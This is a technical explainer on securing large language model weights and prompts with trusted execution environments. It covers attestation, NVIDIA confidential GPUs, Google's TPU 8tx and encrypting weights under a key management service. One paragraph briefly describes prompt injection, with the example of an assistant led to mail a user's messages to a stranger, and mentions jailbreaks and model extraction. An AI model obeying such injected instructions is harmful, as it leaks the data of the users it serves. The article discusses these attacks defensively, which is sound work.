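# Trusted execution environments for training and serving large language models: how to design the security architecture

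## What a trusted execution environment protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates, so that neither the machine's operating system nor its administrators should be able to read or alter what runs there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer TEEs on their clouds, usually as "confidential computing", and running AI models is one of the main uses of TEEs.

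A large language model generates text by doing arithmetic on its weights, which are learned numbers. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Users send the model prompts, which may contain medical notes, contracts or source code. The weights and prompts are usually processed on a computer that belongs to a third party.

### What ordinary encryption leaves open

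Encryption at rest protects the weights while they are stored on disk. Encryption in transit, typically the TLS protocol that web browsers use, protects the prompt on its way to the server. Neither protects the data during computation. To produce a token, the processor multiplies the numbers that represent the prompt by the weights, and it can only do this with unencrypted values. The server therefore decrypts both into memory, where they stay readable while the model is running.

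Several parties can reach the memory that holds a user's data. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential model serving, separates two cases. A company that serves a model from its own machines controls the hardware and the software, so it can read every prompt. A company that rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider also exposes its users' data to that provider, because the host can inspect the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the host's kernel, the telemetry pipeline and the administrative interfaces can each expose a user's data on their own.

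A TEE's isolation blocks reads and writes from outside the environment, including those from the operating system. Memory encryption uses a key that stays in the processor, so a host that dumps the memory gets only ciphertext. The processor also disables debugging aids such as breakpoints and traces, which could bypass both protections. Remote attestation provides a hardware-signed statement of what the TEE has loaded. Without it, a dishonest host could run ordinary software on an ordinary server and claim that it was a TEE, and remote users could not tell.

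### Three parties who do not trust one another

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) names three parties to the computation. The model owner built the model or adapted an existing one with its own data. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider supplies the machines, either as bare infrastructure on which the model owner builds a service or as a finished service that answers requests.

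The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the data owner and the service provider. The data owner wants to hide the prompts and answers from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider has no secret of its own in the exchange, but it wants to be able to assure customers that it cannot see their secrets. This helps it win business from companies that would otherwise keep their models and records in-house.

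A system may protect the weights without protecting the prompts, and vice versa. A TEE that hides a prompt from the cloud may still run software written by the model owner, which may keep a copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it optional for the data owner to be able to audit the software and trace where the data goes. Without that audit, the data owner has to trust the model owner. Calling a system "confidential" is therefore incomplete without stating whose data it hides and from which of the other parties.

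### The cryptographic alternative

Cryptographic methods can process data without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply ciphertexts and return an encrypted answer that only the client can open. Secure multi-party computation splits the input among several computers so that none of them holds all of it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, note that the multi-party method requires many rounds of messages, heavy traffic and, often, an assumption that the computers do not collude. Homomorphic encryption avoids these exchanges but is slow. *OpenPcc* reports that THOR, a homomorphic system from 2025, generates about 0.2 tokens per second. This overstates its speed, because THOR was tested on BERT-Base, which does not generate text, and the figure matches the roughly ten minutes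 THOR takes to process a 128-token input. Newer systems can run Llama-3-8B, a still small model with eight billion weights. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, process a 128-token prompt in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 processor and 25.3 seconds on eight, before the first word of an answer appears. Generating the answer is also slow, largely because of functions that are neither addition nor multiplication. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, timed one of these, a routine step inside the model called softmax, at 44.1 seconds under the usual encryption scheme and 22.2 seconds under their mixture of two schemes. Homomorphic encryption also does not always protect the model's weights, which the server in Fan and colleagues' system holds unencrypted. Deployed designs use TEEs because a TEE computes on plaintext with ordinary instructions and so avoids nearly all of this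 overhead. However, a TEE offers a different kind of assurance. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, point out that its security depends on trust in its manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

### From enclaves to confidential VMs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect what Intel calls an enclave, a part of a single program. In Wang and Oswald's account, the assumed attacker controls the firmware, the hypervisor and the operating system. The attacker can run any privileged instruction, decide how memory is laid out and when the enclave gets processor time, and start, pause or destroy the enclave at will. Even against this attacker, the enclave's code and data should stay secret and unaltered.

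The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for that claim to hold. SGX keeps it small by leaving out the operating system. A smaller base generally means fewer lines of code that could contain a flaw, although Wang and Oswald warn against ranking two designs on size alone. To keep the base small, programmers have to split the application into a trusted part and an untrusted part. That is an unattractive job for a model server, which has many layers of Python code, numerical libraries and device drivers, but it is possible. *OpenPcc* cites a Python runtime by Steiakakis and Vasiliadis that serves models from inside SGX enclaves.

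Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current form of its Secure Encrypted Virtualization, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, so an existing application can move into it without major changes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) outlines the mechanism. Each confidential VM gets its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so plaintext exists only within the processor. The host still starts the virtual machine and allocates the hardware, but the data it handles is encrypted.

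This convenience requires the user to trust more software. The guest operating system, with its drivers and services, is now inside the trust boundary, and a vulnerability in any of them can expose the model. The processors have had vulnerabilities too. Gu and colleagues cite a series of published attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX, which the manufacturers have to fix with firmware and microcode updates. A user therefore needs to know a machine's firmware version as well as its brand of chip.

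Data must also enter and leave the confidential VM. Network cards and disks read memory directly, but they are untrusted, so the VM never gives them access to its private memory. Instead, it encrypts the data, using TLS for the network or disk encryption for storage, and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer outside the protected region, where the device can fetch it. This works because a network card can transfer data without decrypting it.

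Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which do the matrix multiplication and so must hold weights and prompts in plaintext in their own memory. If a confidential virtual machine (VM) sent its data to an ordinary GPU, the data would cross the connecting bus unencrypted and then sit in a device whose memory and debugging functions the host can access. The protected area must therefore include the accelerator and the channel between it and the CPU. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential computing mode, which works only together with a confidential VM on the host.

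### One attestation, step by step

All of these products need a way to convince a remote party that they can be trusted. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334. It defines a set of roles, and one organisation may play several of them. For a language model, the roles are roughly as follows.

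| RATS role | Task | When the model owner protects weights | When the data owner protects a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The confidential VM and its GPU | The same |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip manufacturers | The same |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The chip manufacturers for firmware, the model owner for its software | The chip manufacturers for firmware, the publisher of the server software for the rest |
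| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The model owner or an attestation service | The user's own program or an attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The service that holds the key to the weights | The program that is about to send the prompt |

A model owner who has stored encrypted weights in a rented data centre must decide whether to send the decryption key to a confidential VM there. RFC 9334 gives a very similar example, in which a device manufacturer wants to keep its customers from seeing a machine-learning model on the devices they bought.

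1. The verifier sends the confidential VM a nonce, a number that nobody could have predicted. Its purpose is to defeat replay: without it, a host could record the report of an honest machine and present it again after changing the software.

2. The attester gathers its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software or configuration changes. Measuring usually proceeds in layers as the machine starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel may go on to hash the application. Since each layer's fingerprint is on record before that layer runs, a tampered kernel gets no chance to falsify the entry about itself.

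3. A protected component of the attester puts the measurements and the nonce into one message and signs it with an attestation key. The software under measurement must have no access to this key, or it could write its own reference.

4. The verifier checks the signature, and then asks whose key made it. A certificate from the manufacturer states that the matching private key exists only inside a genuine chip. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to a manufacturer's key that it stored beforehand. The checking stops at this point: the verifier takes it on the manufacturer's word that the chip guards its key and measures correctly, and this makes the chip's key and circuitry the root of trust.

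5. The verifier compares the nonce with the one it sent and the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints of software that it is willing to accept. A policy may demand an exact match, or membership of an approved set, or a firmware version within some range.

6. The verifier signs an attestation result and the relying party decides. It starts from disbelief and applies a policy of its own to the result. If the result satisfies that policy, the model owner's service releases the key; otherwise the weights remain ciphertext.

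The nonce proves that the chip signed the message recently, but the measurements in it may have been taken when the machine started, hours or weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues call the resulting date "rough" and add that the machine's state can change immediately after the signature. A timestamp would be simpler than a nonce, but many TEEs have no clock except the host's.

The manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not whose building it is in. Someone with physical possession of a chip can attempt attacks that a remote intruder cannot, so a verifier that accepts any genuine chip is trusting everyone who has bought one. The verifier can narrow that trust by accepting only the keys of particular machines, or by requiring an endorsement from the machines' owner as well as the manufacturer's.

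The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when thousands of users want to check the same server, because the verifier doesn't have to appraise the server again for each of them. However, a stored result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier appraised it. The choice of route matters little if the verifier and the relying party are the same program.

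### What a TEE does not promise

A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability. The host controls the power supply and the scheduler, so it can stop a confidential VM at any time, though the data inside should stay secret. Gu and colleagues exclude such denial of service from the threat model for both processors and GPUs. They also exclude the more elaborate physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the connections within.

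A TEE also does not check whether the code it runs is safe. Attestation identifies a program by its fingerprint, called a measurement, which does not show how carefully the program handles data. If the server writes every prompt to a log and sends the log elsewhere, it will still do so inside a TEE, and its measurement will still match the reference value. To establish whether the software can be trusted with prompts, someone has to read the source code and verify that it produces the binary with that measurement. Until then, a match shows a user only that the provider is running the software it named.

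A model's answers leave the TEE by design and go to whoever asked the question. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, works as well on a confidential server as on any other. So does prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a document it reads. An assistant with access to a user's mail might send some of it to a stranger this way, even while the memory encryption holds. *OpenPcc* places both attacks outside its scope, along with data poisoning. The weights are exposed in a similar way, because a customer can try to reconstruct a model by collecting a great many of its answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for defences against that kind of extraction as part of protecting a model. The service around the TEE has to provide them, for instance by limiting how much one customer may ask.

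## How NVIDIA's confidential GPUs isolate a model

The confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, has to protect a model's weights as they move from the confidential VM to the GPU and after they arrive. Existing AI programs run in this mode without changes, but the layers beneath them change a great deal. Outsiders can inspect only a small part of those layers because the GPU's firmware and much of NVIDIA's driver software are proprietary.

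Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University inferred how the mechanism works from outside NVIDIA in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), revised for the MLSys 2026 conference as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified the only open-source component, the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, to log its exchanges with the GPU. For what they could not observe, they drew on NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts, and they labelled their own guesses as speculation.

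### What the attacker can do to a GPU

The attacker in their threat model controls the host, as with any confidential VM. He can change the GPU's settings, including the switch for confidential mode, from the host's software or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run a server remotely. He can try to overwrite the GPU's firmware, and he can record and alter traffic on PCIe, the bus between the CPU and the GPU. He can also reassign the GPU from one customer's VM to another's, hoping that readable data is left in its memory.

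NVIDIA counters each of these. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, attestation exposes changed settings, encryption protects data crossing the bus, and the GPU erases its memory before the next customer uses the GPU.

Confidential VMs encrypt a CPU's main memory because it usually sits in separate modules on the mainboard, where someone could tap the wires. The H100's memory sits inside the same package as its processor, and the hardware is not designed to stop attackers who open that package. Gu and colleagues conclude that the H100 does not encrypt this memory while it runs. A firewall on the chip controls who can read it, and the data behind the firewall is plaintext.

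### From power-on to a shared secret

Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of its security tasks. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) boots first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and communicates only with the kernel driver in the confidential VM. The Secure Processor (SEC2) exists specifically for confidential mode. It can decrypt data and check signatures, but it cannot encrypt.

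1. Code in the FSP's read-only memory checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards also carry a separate security controller made by Microchip, which performs its own check.

2. The kernel driver tells the FSP where to find the GSP's first piece of firmware and supplies its hash, public key and signature. The FSP verifies them and starts the GSP.

3. The driver and the GSP carry out a handshake under SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for authenticating a device and agreeing on keys with it. Both sides end up with the same master secret.

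4. The GSP's first firmware fetches, verifies and loads the main firmware. This arrives as a file with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without touching the chip.

5. The GSP verifies and starts SEC2. This happens entirely within the GPU, and Gu and colleagues can only guess that it involves the same kind of signature check.

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws, and an attacker could install an old signed version with a known vulnerability. The GPU therefore also has to report what it is running, which requires an identity that nobody can copy.

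NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU measures certain security fuses and uses the measurements to derive a second key pair for signing attestation reports. The device identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the processor that produces the reports and the only one with access to the device identity key, but a 2023 NVIDIA talk assigns the reports to the FSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because both processors belong to the trusted computing base.

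A verifier inside the confidential VM then checks the GPU in the way Birkholz and colleagues standardised. It assembles a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver three, but the verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. It also compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report with signed lists of accepted values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. A remote model owner also needs evidence that the VM that ran the check is genuine, because otherwise the result can't be trusted.

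### The protected region and its firewall

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90 per cent, as the compute protected region, which holds the weights, prompts and intermediate results. The firewall blocks the host from reading or writing this region over the bus. Once one of the GPU's compute units has accessed the region, any attempt by that unit to access memory outside it causes a fault, so a program running on the GPU can't simply write secrets into unprotected memory.

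The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, small storage cells that software uses to read and set the hardware's state. Gu and colleagues tested this on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. They read the entire 16-megabyte register window on each GPU, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02 per cent in confidential mode, where 99.78 per cent returned zero.

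That 0.02 per cent amounts to 1,042 fields. Some have to stay visible so that the host can manage the hardware, but NVIDIA has not published a list of what they contain. The researchers found no secrets in them, but ask NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why the host needs them. That seems a fair request, since customers currently have no way to judge whether 1,042 is a lot.

### One tensor, from the VM to the GPU and back

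The driver and the GPU derive separate session keys for each path from the master secret, so a key that leaks from one path cannot be used on the others. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. Another 32 belong to the copy engines, the hardware blocks that move data in and out of GPU memory. The H100 uses eight copy engines for secure transfers, and each has four keys, one for each combination of direction and privilege level (the operating system's kernel or ordinary programs).

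The confidential VM first decrypts a tensor, such as the weight matrix for one layer, in its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, and the VM cannot write into the GPU's protected region, so they exchange data through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. The VM exchanges data with network cards and disks in the same way.

CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to run work on the GPU, encrypts the tensor inside the VM with a copy engine's host-to-device key and places the ciphertext in the staging buffer. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, uses an authentication tag to check that nobody has altered it, decrypts it in hardware, and writes the plaintext into the protected region, where the compute units can use it. To return results, the copy engine encrypts them with the device-to-host key as they leave the protected region, and the VM copies them into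 its private memory and decrypts them there.

The host can read the staging buffer at any time, but it sees only ciphertext. It could also save an old message and resend it later. To detect such replays, each channel keeps a counter that is used in encrypting every message. The counter has advanced by the time the host resends the old message, so the authentication tag no longer matches.

Gu and colleagues observed only part of this process directly. They intercepted CUDA's calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, saw CUDA obtain its keys from the kernel driver, and matched those keys to the ones the driver derives after the SPDM handshake. CUDA's remaining steps run in closed software, so they inferred the account of those steps given above, and the path that carries the weights and prompts has the least direct evidence. The inference is strong for weights and the GPU's program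 code, because the firewall leaves large transfers few other routes. It is weaker for the small pieces of data that accompany each job, such as its arguments and launch settings. In ordinary mode, the CPU writes these directly into the GPU as plaintext. Confidential mode rules that out, and Gu and colleagues suppose that SEC2 fetches encrypted copies instead.

### What the host can still see or disturb

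The open kernel driver let the researchers examine five other paths between the CPU and the GPU more closely. The gaps they found there are in the control traffic that surrounds the data, and none of them exposes model weights or prompts to the host.

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP through queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues used 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's development kit to work out what the logged commands did. The driver encrypts the contents of each command and the GSP encrypts each reply, but the headers and the table that records where every queue entry lies stay in plaintext. Confidentiality is incomplete because a header gives the number of elements in its message, and for messages with more than one element this is enough to infer the type of command with high accuracy. Integrity is also incomplete because the host can alter the markers that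 determine which entry comes next, although it cannot forge the contents of a command. Gu and colleagues judge that altering the markers could reorder, repeat or drop commands.

The driver also exchanges small blocks of data with the GSP. The encryption protects their contents, but the transfer times leak information about their size. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one confidential VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host can tell large transfers from small ones by timing them. The researchers recommend making every transfer take equally long or adding random delays. On its own, this leak looks minor because the size of a management message reveals little about a model.

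Unified virtual memory moves pages of data between CPU and GPU memory as a program needs them. Its commands contain memory addresses, so the driver encrypts them, and the GPU runs them from queues inside the protected region. The driver first creates those queues through a channel to SEC2, using commands that are signed but not encrypted. These commands set up sixteen more channels, each of which alternates between running a fixed step that decrypts the next batch of instructions into the protected region and running that batch.

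The signatures prevent the host from inserting its own commands into the SEC2 channel, but the channel's queue pointers and completion signals are neither signed nor encrypted. The 2025 version of the paper argues that tampering with them amounts to denial of service, which the threat model excludes. The 2026 version instead counts the exposed fields as a loss of confidentiality and the possible tampering as a partial loss of execution integrity.

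SEC2's inability to encrypt also causes a problem when the GPU erases memory. The driver sends signed commands, and SEC2 overwrites the memory in chunks, sending a completion signal after each one. The signature guarantees that the host has not changed the commands, but nothing protects the completion signals, so the driver has no cryptographic assurance that the erasure took place. As a second safeguard, SEC2 can reset the GPU in a way that deletes all shared keys and wipes the memory before it becomes accessible over the bus. Earlier drivers reused a general key for the erase commands, while later ones have two dedicated keys. One is not yet used, and the researchers speculate that NVIDIA intends it for encrypting the commands.

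Error reports were the best protected. When a program on the GPU accesses invalid memory, the GSP encrypts the report before passing it to the driver. The host sees only a pointer that advances with each new report. Because such faults are rare, Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.

The researchers disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the queue metadata along with the contents. Their paper doesn't mention a reply from the company.

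### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The H100 launched with three limits that matter for large models: its protection covered only one GPU, data in GPU memory was unencrypted, and everything had to pass through a staging buffer. NVIDIA has since released the Blackwell generation and announced Rubin, whose main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
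|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of GPU memory | None, according to Gu and colleagues | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Encryption of NVLink, the link between GPUs | None | Planned | NVIDIA places the links inside the protected domain |
| Direct access to the confidential VM's memory | No | Planned; driver version 590 still used staging buffers | Unsettled |
| Several GPUs in one protected system | Not at first; later in "Protected PCIe" mode | Planned with encrypted links | 72 GPUs |

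Sources contradict each other only on the first row. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's memory holds plaintext. NVIDIA's confidential computing page, however, says the technology "encrypts and protects data during execution" and lists all three generations as supported, which could easily be read to mean that GPU memory is encrypted. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA promises protection of "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which a firewall could provide just as well as encryption. Neither phrase establishes whether Blackwell or Rubin encrypts GPU memory. An architect deciding today should assume that it contains plaintext and that its secrecy depends on the firewall and on the chip's package staying shut.

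#### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's GPUs do this over NVLink, a much faster connection than PCIe, and through switch chips that join the links. The first H100 software had no confidential mode for multiple GPUs. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, which lets one confidential VM use several GPUs but encrypts only the PCIe traffic. Data on NVLink travels in plaintext because encrypting it would have slowed it down too much. Anyone able to tap the links or switches could read or tamper with the intermediate results, which the model computes from users' prompts.

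Gu and colleagues outline a scheme for closing this gap in which each pair of GPUs has its own key, so a server with eight GPUs needs 28 keys. One GPU cannot access another's protected region, so the sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer in the small part of its memory outside that region. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected region.

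NVIDIA was expected to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell. For Rubin, the company describes a broader "unified security domain" that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. In a technical blog post, NVIDIA calls this the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The trade article *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every bus in the rack and the entire NVLink network are encrypted. That may well be right, but NVIDIA's phrase "unified security domain" is less specific.

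#### Doing without the staging buffer

The staging buffer slows transfers because the CPU has to encrypt and copy the data it sends. It also makes protection less certain, because driver developers must decide for each kind of data whether to protect it. The plaintext headers in the command queues show that some data can be left unprotected. Trusted I/O, the planned remedy, lets a device that has proved its identity read and write the confidential VM's private memory directly.

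Both the CPU and the GPU have to support this. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. A trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU over SPDM, checks its measurements against a policy and passes the evidence to the confidential VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, hardware at either end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic between them. On Intel's system, a marker bit on each packet identifies it as trusted. The IOMMU, which controls which memory each device can reach, then confines the GPU to the VM that accepted it. This arrangement enlarges the trusted computing base, because a flaw in the GPU's firmware could now expose the VM's own memory.

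Direct access also needs support from the driver and the kernel. Under NVIDIA's driver version 590, Hopper and Blackwell still relied on encrypted transfers through staging buffers, according to the release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more support to follow in later kernels. Anyone planning a Blackwell system around direct access should therefore check the driver and kernel versions as well as the chip.

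Besides confidential VMs, NVIDIA now offers "confidential bare metal", in which a model owner runs and verifies a whole dedicated machine and the company that houses it stays outside the trust boundary.

### Google's TPU 8tx

Google's own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), had no confidential mode until late 2026. On 9 November 2026 Google and AMD announced the TPU 8tx, which AMD describes as the first cloud TPU system with "hardware-enforced confidential computing". "First" here means first among Google's TPUs, as confidential GPUs were already on the market.

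The 8tx combines the chip from the TPU 8t, Google's processor for training large models, with AMD EPYC host CPUs. Google's other eighth-generation systems with a known host use Axion, Google's own Arm-based CPU. Google has not directly explained the choice of EPYC, but TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* points to a likely reason: the machines on Google's list of supported confidential VMs all use AMD SEV or Intel TDX, and none runs on Axion.

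The design AMD describes resembles Trusted I/O more than the H100's staging buffer. The system verifies the accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data remain encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit between the host and the accelerators. For data the TPU is computing on, AMD promises "hardware isolation" rather than encryption. This wording suggests that data in the TPU's own memory may be plaintext behind a firewall, as on the H100, but AMD's statement is too brief to confirm it.

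Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the product page for the whole family, recommends the 8tx for confidential inference and small-scale training and lists it as "coming soon". The page does not specify whether the TPU encrypts its memory, what its attestation reports measure, who can verify them or how the chips protect the links between them. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* found no specifications, prices or shipping dates. No outside team has yet had the chance to examine the system as Gu and colleagues examined the H100.

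The gaps will matter more if the hardware leaves Google's buildings. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, said selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, according to TechRadar. A model owner whose weights run there would depend on attestation to know what the machine is doing with them. When Google announced this, its documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential VMs.

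## How Anthropic and Pattern Labs would protect weights and their keys

A confidential GPU hides weights from the host once they are in its protected region. The model owner still has to deliver the weights in encrypted form and decide which machines may have the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper describes a reference design for this, including the parts a system needs and the checks between them. It does not describe servers that either company runs.

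The design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker may be an intruder or any of the three parties.

### Three components

The inference service runs on the service provider's host. A small program inside the TEE decrypts the weights, loads the model and runs prompts through it. Programs outside the TEE start it, fetch the encrypted model and relay its messages through a predefined tunnel, which is its only connection to the outside. The program itself is unencrypted, so the provider can read it before starting it. Developers therefore have to keep secrets out of it, including the model's architecture, which arrives encrypted along with the weights. Because the program doesn't contain the architecture, it can serve many models and rarely has to change.

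Model provisioning encrypts a finished model so that its owner can keep it in ordinary cloud storage. The design protects the weights only from this point on, so attackers can still target any plaintext copy left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies or, more ambitiously, training the model inside a TEE as well.

The build environment compiles and packages the program that will run in the TEE. An attacker who compromises the build environment can add code that will run in the one place where the weights are plaintext, without having to break a TEE.

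The design depends on what the accelerator supports. An accelerator that can attest and decrypt by itself can get the key directly. The CPU then only forwards ciphertext, and the software on the host needs no protection. The H100 needs a second TEE, the confidential VM that passes it the weights. An accelerator with no confidential mode can still be attached to a TEE on the CPU, but the weights then cross the bus in plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

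Prompts need protections beyond those for the weights, because a service provider that terminates the user's TLS connection outside the TEE can read every prompt. To prevent this, the user's program can check the TEE's attestation and encrypt the prompt with the TEE's public key, so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

### Encrypting a terabyte of weights

To provision a model, its owner generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it. The owner then has a key management service (KMS) encrypt, or "wrap", the data key with a second key that never leaves the KMS. This arrangement is called envelope encryption. The wrapped data key can be stored with the weights because only the KMS can decrypt it. The KMS handles only a few dozen bytes, however large the model is.

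A thief who finds the files still needs the KMS to grant a request, because there is no plaintext key to copy. The KMS can refuse requests and log them.

AES-GCM is a common way to encrypt the weights themselves, and it adds an authentication tag that lets the TEE detect any change. Dworkin (2007) specified the method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*.

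AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. GCM runs AES on a nonce and a 32-bit counter to produce a stream of pseudorandom blocks, and combines each of them with one block of data. The counter would repeat after 2^32 steps, so a message may contain at most 2^32 − 2 blocks:

(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes = 2^36 − 32 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 GB.

A terabyte (10^12 bytes) divided by the limit is 14.55, so the weights need at least 15 messages. A tebibyte (2^40 bytes), which some software also labels a terabyte, needs 17, because 16 full messages hold 512 bytes too few.

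Each message needs its own nonce. If two messages share both a nonce and a key, GCM combines them with the same pseudorandom blocks. An attacker can cancel those blocks out by combining the two ciphertexts, which reveals how the two pieces of the model differ. According to Dworkin, the attacker can probably also recover the secret value used to compute the tags and forge new tags. An attacker who knows some of the original weights can then sabotage the model by choosing what the TEE will decrypt in their place.

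The model owner can take nonces from a counter, which never repeats unless someone resets it, or pick them at random. Random nonces can collide by chance, so Dworkin limits them to 2^32 messages per key. Fifteen messages are far below this limit, but cutting a terabyte into 4,096-byte pages produces about 244 million messages, so the eighteenth complete encryption under the same key would exceed it.

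Fifteen messages is the minimum, but a poor choice in practice. Each tag covers a whole message, and the TEE should not use any part of a message until it has checked the tag, so each message would tie up 68.7 GB of memory. Forging a tag also becomes easier as messages get longer. With one-gigabyte messages, the model owner needs 1,000 12-byte nonces and 1,000 16-byte tags, which add only 28 kilobytes.

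When the model is split, each tag protects only its own piece, so a host could swap two pieces or substitute one from an older version encrypted under the same key. To prevent this, the model owner can include the model's version and each piece's position in the additional data that GCM authenticates without encrypting. Using a new data key for every version is also wise, since it prevents pieces of different versions from being mixed and makes it safe to restart the counter with each version.

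NIST (2024) has decided to revise the standard by dropping tags shorter than 96 bits and clarifying the guidance on nonces. Its list of changes does not include the message limit, but it has also asked for comments on GCM variants for very fast applications, one of which would use 256-bit blocks.

### How the TEE gets the data key

When a server starts, it has the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key but cannot open either. Key release then proceeds as follows.

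1. The host starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into it.

2. The program in the TEE generates an ephemeral key pair, which it will use only for this exchange. The private key stays in the TEE's memory.

3. The program requests an attestation document that contains its measurements and the ephemeral public key. The hardware signs the document.

4. The program opens a TLS connection to the KMS through the host's tunnel and sends the document and the wrapped data key.

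5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy. The policy must also reject any TEE running in debug mode, because the host could inspect its memory.

6. If everything passes, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the ephemeral public key and sends it back.

7. The program decrypts the data key with its private key. It then decrypts the weights piece by piece, checks each tag and loads the model.

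The hardware has to sign the public key together with the measurements. Otherwise, the host could attach its own public key to a genuine attestation document and receive the data key in a form it could decrypt.

These steps omit a nonce from the KMS, the usual protection against replayed attestation. A host that resends an old document normally gains nothing, because only the old TEE's private key can decrypt the data key the KMS returns, and that private key disappeared with the TEE. If an attacker had extracted the private key, though, the old document would keep working as long as the policy accepted its measurements. Implementers would therefore do well to add the nonce.

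### Where to put the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner's account with the cloud provider that runs the model | Convenient, often with built-in support for checking attestation | Whoever takes over the account, or the provider's own systems, can release the key |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | The cloud account has no power over the key | Mistakes in a custom KMS, and attacks on its connection to the TEE over an outside network |
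| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Mistakes in a custom KMS, and loss of the key if the TEE stops |

In the white paper's example of the first failure, a model owner keeps encrypted weights in Amazon's S3 storage and the wrapping key in Amazon's KMS. The key's policy lets only a TEE with the approved measurement use it. An attacker takes over the account of one of the owner's administrators. He finds the encrypted weights in S3, looks up which KMS key protects them and edits its policy to give himself permission to decrypt. The KMS then unwraps the data key for him, and he can decrypt the weights on any computer.

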